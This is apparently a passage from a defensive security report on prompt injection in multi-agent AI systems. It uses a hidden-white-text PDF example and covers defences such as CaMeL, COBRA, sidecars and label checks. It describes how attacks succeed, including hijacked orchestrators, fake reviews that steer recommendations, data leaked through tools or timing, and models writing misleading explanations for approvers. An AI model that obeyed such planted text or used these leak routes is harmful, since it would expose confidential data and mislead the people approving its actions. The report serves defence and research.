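The first version of the draft dates from March 2026, according to SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?*. Slides from the IETF's 126th meeting show that WIMSE, its working group on identity for software workloads, had not yet called for adoption. By 9 September 2026, the record for Kasselman and colleagues' document showed that the group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a working-group version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. OpenAI's August guide still describes it as an individual draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which is not yet a standard.

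### What A2A provides and leaves open

An early version of the A2A Protocol specification required servers to authenticate every request. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, also lets an agent pause a task when it needs further authority. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that if the agent that requested the task is working for another agent, it can pause its own task too. The request for authority can then pass up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

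The pause doesn't authorise anything by itself. A2A doesn't define what a resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, and an agent must not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task. Each agent must check authorisation on every operation, using rules its operator sets.

Those rules are also hard to apply to A2A messages, which have no field for the skill or action the sender wants. The receiving agent infers this from the message's contents. A policy engine can check an MCP request because the request names a tool, but if the manufacturer's orchestrator sent an A2A message to an outside agent, a policy engine between them would have only free text to check.

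AGNTCY, an open project that develops identity software for agents, proposes an extension in which the sender declares the skill, actions and resources it expects to use. The declaration may only narrow what the sender could already do. Otherwise an agent could gain access to Birch's contract by listing it in the declaration. White text in the PDF could influence a declaration made after the model reads the PDF. If the sender had declared only Alder's contract before then, a later request for Birch's would show up as a mismatch.

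AGNTCY also calls for a standard credential tied to one A2A task. Its example lists the user, the chain of agents, the task, the permitted action, the affected resource and an expiry time. AGNTCY's own identity service doesn't issue such credentials yet. They also wouldn't enforce the user's objective, because it is written in ordinary prose and no server can check a call against it.

### Proposals for sensitive data

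Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, had earlier suggested seven changes for payments, identity documents and personal details:

- Tokens for sensitive operations expire after 30 seconds to 5 minutes, or after one use.
- Users confirm sensitive transactions with a second check, such as a fingerprint or a code.
- Each token covers a precise action, such as paying $1,000 to one hotel on one date.
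- Messages include a field for the user's consent.
- Sensitive data goes directly from the user to the service that needs it, without passing through agents.
- One approval can cover a related series of payments.
- The protocol supports existing payment rules.

In their example, a user asks an agent to book a holiday. Without the changes, the booking agent receives a payment token that lasts for hours or days, and the user's agent can read the whole calendar, including medical appointments. With the changes, the payment token lasts five minutes and covers only the approved bookings, and the user's agent can read only which dates are free.

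Narrow tokens and direct transfer would limit what a hijacked agent could do. The consent field is a weaker protection unless something outside the agents confirms it, because a model that has read an injected instruction could fill in the field itself. In the revised example, the user's agent also hands the payment token to the booking agent. Ghumare recommends sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read credentials sent in a message. If the payment token leaked, the bank's own check with the user would still give some protection.

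### Checking whether a request fits the task

A company might instead have a model check whether each request to another agent is related to the user's original task and likely to advance it. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2025) examined defences of this kind, including LlamaFirewall, and devised attacks that passed the checks even when advanced models made the judgment. These attacks are of the same type as the false error messages that redirected orchestrators in the earlier experiments by Triedman and colleagues.

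Such attacks work because a harmful step can look helpful. If, according to the white text, Alder can't complete its quotation without current market prices, fetching Birch's contract seems to advance the task. The checker may also see only part of the history. For instance, the orchestrator's request to the records agent doesn't show that the need for market prices came from a PDF. A stricter checker would block more of these requests, but also more legitimate steps not mentioned in the original task. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict here.

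ControlValve adapts control-flow integrity, a technique that stops a hijacked program from jumping to code it should not run next. It generates a graph showing which agents may follow which, and a set of rules for each call. It then blocks any call that departs from the graph or breaks a rule.

For a supplier's email, the permitted path could be:

intake → orchestrator → records → orchestrator → correspondence

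If a false error directed the orchestrator to call the payment agent, the call would fail because the graph has no such transition. A similar graph could have stopped the ServiceNow attack, in which an agent that categorised tickets recruited a second agent that could change records.

The request for Birch's prices is harder to stop because it follows the same path as the legitimate lookup. Only a rule on the call, such as "look up only the supplier that sent the email", can block the request and still allow the lookup. Code can enforce that rule by comparing two supplier names. If a model had to judge whether a free-text message obeyed a vaguer rule, an attacker could again try to deceive the model. The graph also has to permit more paths when the right next agent depends on what a document says.

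Wherever the check happens, the agent under attack shouldn't run it. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, argue that a manipulated agent can't reliably block its own leaks. They propose running a separate program, called a "sidecar", beside each agent to intercept its messages and external calls. The sidecar can allow a message, remove parts of it, block it or refer it to the user. It gets its policies from a central service that the agents can't change.

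A sidecar could base its check on the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels. That would let it distinguish Alder's contract from Birch's even when the same two agents exchange them. Fixed rules handle clear cases, while a "semantic" engine evaluates context, possibly using a model. An attacker might manipulate that model too, so the manufacturer should use fixed rules for decisions about suppliers' prices. Tran and colleagues present their architecture as a starting point for research.

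### What official and industry guidance asks for

OWASP's list describes risks more than it sets requirements. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises insecure communication between agents as unauthenticated or unprotected messages. A company could address much of that by signing messages, but its agents could still forward an injected request. OWASP covers that danger separately, as agent goal hijack, so a company that assigned each risk to a different team could miss the connection.

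The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI has also summarised public responses about agent security. This work is preparation for later standards, so companies can't yet use it as a checklist.

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends limiting what the harness will carry out for a confused model. OpenAI's guide applies the same idea to enterprise permissions and states that untrusted context alone must not be able to authorise a consequential action.

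| Source | What it contributes on requests between agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2026 list | Identifies forged messages, misuse of inherited access and hijacked goals as risks | Voluntary |
| NIST and CAISI's agent work | Collects evidence and prepares standards | Voluntary |
| NCSC's article | Advises limiting the effects of a confused model | Advice |
| OpenAI's guide | Recommends task-scoped authority and independent checks on consequential actions | A vendor's advice |
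| IETF working-group draft | Specifies identities, tokens and delegation | Work in progress |
| A2A 1.0 | Requires an authorisation check on each operation | Applies to software that claims to conform |

None of these documents is legally binding on the manufacturer. "MUST" in a protocol or an IETF draft means that software has to do something to conform, and a company can choose other software. A customer could make any of these documents binding by writing it into a contract.

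Existing law still applies when an agent does the work. Louck and colleagues give the example of PSD2, the European Union's payment services directive, which requires strong customer authentication for certain transactions even if the agent has a valid token.

### What a person needs to see before approving

These designs all send some decisions to a person, and how useful that is depends on what the person sees. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. AGNTCY adds the objective the person originally delegated, because an action that looks routine may make little sense given that objective.

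AGNTCY's current approval notification shows only the calling agent, the agent or server receiving the call, and the tool. For the manufacturer, it might show that the correspondence agent has requested the mail server's `send_email` tool. A buyer would see the same notification for a polite reply as for one containing Birch's price.

A more useful request would show:

- The recipient, Alder, and the full text of the email.
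- The task, which is to answer Alder's questions about its own contract and invoices.
- The protected data in the draft, a price from Birch's contract, and the fact that Alder may not read it.
- The outside content that influenced the draft, Alder's PDF.

The harness should take these facts from the tool call and its labels. If the correspondence agent's model wrote the explanation, the white text could lead it to give a convincing reason for including the price. OWASP lists this among its ten risks and describes polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions.

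The approval must also cover the action the person saw. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own interface isn't enough and an authorisation server has to issue a matching grant. For an email, the manufacturer could tie that grant to the recipient and the exact text, so that any later change would need a new approval. The draft acknowledges that the standard it suggests for contacting the user doesn't fit mid-task approvals very well.

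### How much can approval achieve?

People may approve requests automatically if they receive too many, which is called consent fatigue or approval fatigue. Suppose the manufacturer sends 60 replies a day on 250 working days a year and asks a buyer to approve each one. Those 15,000 approvals would take about 83 hours a year at 20 seconds each. If ten of the replies contain something harmful, a buyer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, and nothing in the buyer's daily experience would reveal the mistake.

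The evidence on how often this happens with agents is weaker than the reasoning. Louck and colleagues call consent fatigue well documented and compare it to people accepting repeated login prompts, but they cite a security company's article and don't measure it themselves. The GitHub MCP researchers don't measure what they suspect about "Always Allow" either, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person always agrees when they count approvals. None of these sources shows how often a trained buyer would catch Birch's price in a draft, or how quickly that rate would fall over a day.

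Louck and colleagues propose combining related requests into one approval. This works well for booking a holiday, where the flight, hotel and taxi have known prices and the user can check them together. It works less well for a supplier's email if the buyer has to approve actions before the agents have prepared them. For example, approving "all replies to Alder today" would include a reply that nobody had written yet.

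The manufacturer can reduce the number of approval requests more safely by using fixed rules for ordinary cases. A reply can go without review if it contains only facts Alder may read and fits an approved form, such as a contract's end date. The buyer would then review only exceptions, such as releasing another supplier's price or accepting a quotation. Before accepting a quotation, the buyer should open the PDF, because the white text may have made the model extract a wrong price, which would then appear in the approval request.

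## What can still go wrong when agents read external content?

Suppose the manufacturer has installed all the main controls. A quarantined model reads Alder's PDF, and a planning model that never receives the text chooses the steps. Every record has a reader list and an integrity label. A gateway decides which model provider may receive which data. The task token covers only Alder's contract, Alder's invoices, the quotation record and one email to Alder. An attacker could still use the white text to try any of the following:

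| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Obtain Birch's price | Fails: the planning model never reads the request, the token doesn't cover Birch's contract, and Alder isn't on its reader list |
| Send the reply to a new address | Fails: the token permits one email, to Alder |
| Change Alder's bank details | Fails: the payment agent accepts only trusted data |
| Get a contract sent to an unapproved model | Fails: the gateway picks the model by the data's label |
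| Accept the quotation in the reply | Fails if replies must fit an approved form, but may succeed if a model writes them freely |
| Give a buyer a false price or a false claim about Birch | Succeeds: a buyer may read untrusted text |
| Leave a note that later tasks rely on | Succeeds if the note loses its label |

These results rest on the assumption that the controls keep working when agents pass data to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* comes closest to testing it. The paper presents a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, the design that turns a request into a fixed program. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

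The orchestrator's planning model never received that instruction, but its program pasted the summary containing it into a request to the notification agent. Although each agent followed its rules, the attack worked because the notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model therefore read the injected text and added the email.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction field and a data field. The harness keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction field. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the separate fields lowered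 it by another 3.2 points. The drop was smaller with the strongest models.

The test used a fixed set of attacks, and one model, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without any protection. The test covers isolation but not reader lists, the rules about who may receive data, because the team switched those off. It also doesn't cover shared memory or agents that message each other without an orchestrator.

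### Facts that change a recommendation

External content can change an agent's decision without giving it an instruction, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgment manipulation. For example, a buyer asks an agent which supplier to use next year. A PDF from one supplier, Alder, falsely states that inspectors found mould in the warehouse of a competitor, Birch, and the agent recommends Alder. Every label check passes, because the agent writes only to the buyer, who is allowed to read everything it used.

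In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of false safety warnings in online reviews on agents. They invented a travel company, LocalGems, and added reviews that accused its competitors of dangerous conduct and recommended LocalGems. The agents chose LocalGems in 60.4% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the planted text gave the model instructions and 6.8% when the reviews only praised LocalGems. Across six models, the success rate of the safety warnings ranged from 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

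Two commercial injection detectors let through 100% and 78% of the safety warnings, but only 54% and 16% of the instructions. On a page with 120 reviews, four false ones worked about as well as 32.

The attack worked on browser products too. The team put a poisoned page online and asked four agents for a recommendation 20 times each. Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose LocalGems every time, Perplexity's Comet 60% of the time and OpenAI's Codex browser 20%. These reviews went beyond facts, though. One published example ends by urging readers to choose LocalGems, which is close to an instruction even if it isn't addressed to a model.

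As a remedy, Zendel and colleagues told agents to find independent support before ruling out a provider on safety grounds. On three models, this cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The attacker in this test did not adapt, and a real one could post the same story from several accounts. The rule also delays the agent's response to genuine warnings. If one honest customer reported mould at Birch, the agent would wait for another source before acting.

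Checking that each statement is true isn't enough either. Alder could truthfully write that a fire stopped production at Birch's plant in March and leave the agent to conclude that Birch is unreliable. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model use the evidence already supplied to write single sentences that cast doubt on one step from that evidence to the correct conclusion. In one case, a note about a program writing safely to memory led a model to declare the whole program safe, despite an unrelated flaw.

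The attacker tried up to ten sentences on each question that a model had first answered correctly. At least one sentence reversed the answer 54.9% of the time for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight models. The open-weight average overstates the effect because many of those models' correct answers about software flaws were probably luck. Guessing would score 50% on that half of the test, and all ten open-weight models scored below 60%. On the medical questions alone, the rate was 57.8% for proprietary models and 66.8% for open-weight models.

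Alder would rarely have ten attempts with feedback. When the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing any response, success against GPT-5.6 Terra on the medical questions fell from 47.6% to 26.8%. Adding more agents does not reliably help. In one test, debate between agents raised the share of wrong answers from 50.0% to 59.5%.

The manufacturer could have the harness show the source beside each claim, so the buyer sees that only Alder has reported mould at Birch. This gives the buyer a little more to read, and it helps only if the buyer is suspicious of a competitor's claim.

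### Harmful choices that the plan allows

A plan for handling an unfamiliar web page needs alternatives. Suppose a buyer asks an agent to order boxes through an online marketplace. The planning model writes the plan without seeing the page, so it includes two options: order the usual box if it is in stock, or the closest substitute if it isn't. Another seller posts a fake marketplace notice that the usual box has sold out, and the agent orders that seller's more expensive box. The plan allowed either order, and the attacker only influenced which one the agent placed.

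*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduced the term branch steering for this attack. The attack is a particular problem for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs and websites by clicking and typing, because nearly everything on their screens may be untrusted. A tool call to send an email includes the recipient, which a policy can check. A click includes only a screen position, and the same click could open a menu or confirm a payment.

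*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, which sets limits on each branch before the agent opens the page. For the boxes, the limits might allow only the usual product and two named substitutes. Code outside the model then checks the web requests that clicks produce and any MCP calls.

In the COBRA team's own benchmark, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a plain two-model agent, which only separated planning from reading. None succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the two-model agent's task completion when there was no attack. But each group of attacks targeted one of COBRA's components, and the benchmark counted an attack as successful only if it caused a harmful action that violated COBRA's limits. The result therefore confirms that the components work, but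 it doesn't show that the limits cover every harm.

Tests on other teams' benchmarks show more of the gaps:

- With limits only on which sites the agent could contact, 14 of 19 unauthorised web requests succeeded, because they went to a site the task needed. A list of permitted operations on each site, called a sitemap, stopped all 19.
- Two further attacks depended on the meaning of free text in a permitted field, which COBRA doesn't check.
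- In 13 of 1,223 attacks by hostile tools, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one and the server did something different with it. COBRA could not detect these.

COBRA also can't enforce a price limit when a checkout request contains only product numbers. It would have to read the total from the screen, where an advert could show a fake one.

The protection costs money and reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model. Few websites publish sitemaps, so Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a crawler to draft them. Its drafts contained every operation needed for about 70% of the website tasks they checked. Someone would have to correct each draft and keep it up to date.

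### Outside text that becomes company knowledge

Provenance is the record of where data came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can lose this record when it saves a note. Suppose Alder's email says, "Please send future payments to this account," and the agent saves "Alder's payments go to this account." The note keeps the account number but now looks like a confirmed procedure instead of a request, so a filter has no suspicious wording to find. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the stored text later cannot recover the discarded source.

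This can happen even if an agent has no memory feature. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines the summaries that coding agents make when a session grows too long. A developer can add a check at the point where a memory manager decides what to save, but compaction has to process the whole history, and its summary mixes the user's words with those of outsiders.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives a small demonstration with a coding assistant. A web page falsely claimed that a project had moved to a different database. An assistant with ordinary memory accepted the claim every time. An assistant that gave web content little weight never accepted it directly from the page, but always did when it came through a trusted tool that had read the page. Keeping the original source attached to the claim brought the error rate back to zero.

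That remedy also made the protected assistant ignore a true correction from the web and give the wrong answer, while the ordinary assistant answered correctly. The manufacturer's agents might similarly disregard Alder's genuine notice of a new delivery address until someone confirmed it.

Default labels can hide where text came from, even when the text hasn't been rewritten. GitHub, for example, approves content in private repositories by default, including an outsider's email that an employee has pasted into an issue. Microsoft also labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted, and its sample policy for Teams messages relies on such labels. If an agent read Alder's white text in a private issue, its conversation would still be labeled fully trusted, so the policy would let it post Birch's price to people who aren't allowed to see it. This is an inference from the published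 rules, and neither company has reported this result.

The manufacturer could require employees to mark pasted text as untrusted, but some would forget. It could instead treat every private issue as untrusted until someone endorses it, but that would block a lot of ordinary work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that the harness label data by the channel it arrives through, never by its wording. A tool's output stays untrusted if the tool used untrusted input, and repeating a claim doesn't make it more trusted. A note copied from Alder's email would therefore keep its label, but if an employee pasted the email, the harness would label it trusted because employees are a trusted channel.

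### Hijacked accounts and mistaken approvals

A correct label doesn't show that a statement is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) makes this point about stored memories, whose trust level records only how they arrived. If an attacker takes over a buyer's account, the attacker's messages carry the buyer's label. Signing the messages doesn't help, because a compromised system can put a valid signature on an invented event, as *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) notes.

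The argument for this gap is based on how labels work, and these sources don't measure how often it leads to harm. A partial remedy is to confirm important changes another way, such as by calling Alder on a phone number already on file before changing its bank details. Each call takes a few minutes and delays the change, so the company would reserve calls for actions it can't easily reverse.

A person or program can also approve malicious content by mistake. Garby and colleagues tested an agent with label checks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent's program endorsed them.

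Labels cannot distinguish the genuine request from the attacker's, because both come from untrusted files. Removing the agent's ability to endorse data blocked the attack but also made legitimate tasks of this kind impossible. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to stop.

The low overall rate is also weaker evidence for the label checks than it seems. In two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the agent's plan would never have called. Only 423 of the runs tested the label checks.

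Requiring several approvals would make a single mistake less damaging. But *PerMIT* acknowledges that honest approvers can still promote a poisoned memory, even when the attacker controls too few accounts to do it alone. Three buyers who read the same convincing PDF may all make the same mistake, and more approval requests worsen approval fatigue.

Having a model decide what to release has similar limits. FlowSeal, the defence that looks for paraphrased private records, misses some leaks and blocks some harmless messages. Shim and colleagues report that it added 37% to response time and cost $0.017 per run. These errors matter more than the price, since the manufacturer would pay only about a dollar a day for 60 replies.

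### Tools and channels without labels

An agent can send Birch's price to a currency converter if nobody has written a label function for that tool. The converter's operator then receives the price, even though the agent sends no email.

*Silent Egress* (2026) used recorded network traffic to show that agents could send out sensitive data through tool calls that their written answers did not reveal, so reading the answers alone can miss a leak. Checking every tool call is better but still incomplete, because a harness may detect the call but not what the tool does next, such as starting another program or contacting another service (*AGATE*, 2026).

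COBRA has the same problem outside web requests and MCP. In one benchmark, 30 of the 51 attacks used channels that COBRA's web checks did not cover, such as the protocol for sending email. Separating planning from reading still stopped all 30.

Microsoft suggests using a tool's MCP annotations when the tool has no labels. An agent could then send only public data to a read-only tool that contacts the outside world. That rule would prevent the agent from sending Birch's price to the converter. It would also block a courier lookup containing a private delivery address until someone wrote a more precise policy for that tool.

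A firewall that permits only approved destinations applies even to programs that the harness can't monitor. But it can't detect what an approved service does with the data, and employees will have to request access whenever an agent needs a new site.

### What a delay or a missing reply reveals

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret from the way the system behaves. Suppose the manufacturer's agent immediately confirms any quotation below the current lowest price and refers the rest to a buyer, who answers the next day. If Birch has the lowest price, Alder can send a quotation and tell from the speed of the reply whether it is lower than Birch's.

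Each quotation answers one yes-or-no question for Alder about Birch's price, and five well-chosen questions can be enough to identify the price. None of the replies mentions Birch, so a control that labels them only by their wording would let them all through.

According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's developers analysed leaks through requests made only under a certain condition, errors that change later actions, and timing. CaMeL's strict mode treats every action under a condition as dependent on the data in that condition. If that data included Birch's price, the policy engine would block the immediate confirmation to Alder. Strict mode addresses the conditional requests and errors that the developers studied, and CaMeL programs cannot access the clock used in the timing example. Strict mode also means that harmless replies need approval more often.

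PolicySniff demonstrates a channel that no check on tool calls covers. A program that shares a graphics processor with the model measures how its own calculations run and infers which policy the model is working under. The attacker must be able to run code on the same processor, which a supplier can't do by sending email. A company worried about this could pay for dedicated hardware.

A simpler fix for the quotations is available: the manufacturer could send every supplier the same acknowledgement at the same hour and have a buyer announce decisions later. Suppliers would wait longer for answers, and the agent would be somewhat less useful. Limiting each supplier to two revised quotations would slow the search further, but it would also restrict honest bargaining.

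### Should one agent have both kinds of access?

Some researchers respond to these gaps by keeping sensitive access away from any agent that reads open content. Willison's advice on the lethal trifecta implies this approach, and so, for the most part, does Meta's Rule of Two, unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent. Security then doesn't depend on thousands of correct labels. If the agent that reads Alder's PDF and writes to Alder can't access Birch's contract, a wrong label on that contract can't expose it through that agent.

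The manufacturer could no longer automatically answer suppliers' questions about contracts and invoices. Staff would have to approve each reply, or suppliers would have to log in to a portal and choose from fixed questions. The rule also doesn't stop false information from misleading an agent, so an agent with no access to private data can still recommend the wrong supplier.

Others accept the combination for limited tasks. In SC Media, a writer at the security company Sophos argues that the agents companies want usually need private data, outside content and the ability to act. The writer has seen pilots fail because restrictions left the agents ineffective, and advises companies to assume that an attacker will take control of the model, then limit the damage with isolated processes, protected credentials, network filters, human approval and logs. Microsoft makes a related case for labels,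 which let an agent work alone until an action breaks a rule.

Those who take this approach accept that some attacks will succeed within the limits. The Sophos writer concedes that a sandbox, which confines what an agent's software can reach, won't stop an agent from misusing secrets and internet access it legitimately needs. The writer also says that no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, though Microsoft's Agent Framework supports the Dual LLM pattern in a module that is still experimental. Sophos and Microsoft both sell security products, so they benefit if companies deploy agents with more controls.

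The two positions differ most on broad tasks. Answering Alder's questions about its own contract involves one recipient, a few records and a reply that can follow a fixed form. The company can list what an attacker could still achieve and decide whether it can accept the loss. If a buyer asks an agent to research suppliers across the web and negotiate using every existing contract, nobody can write that list in advance. The company would then lose much less by splitting the work than from an open-ended leak. One agent could browse without access to contracts, and the buyer could compare its findings with the company's prices.
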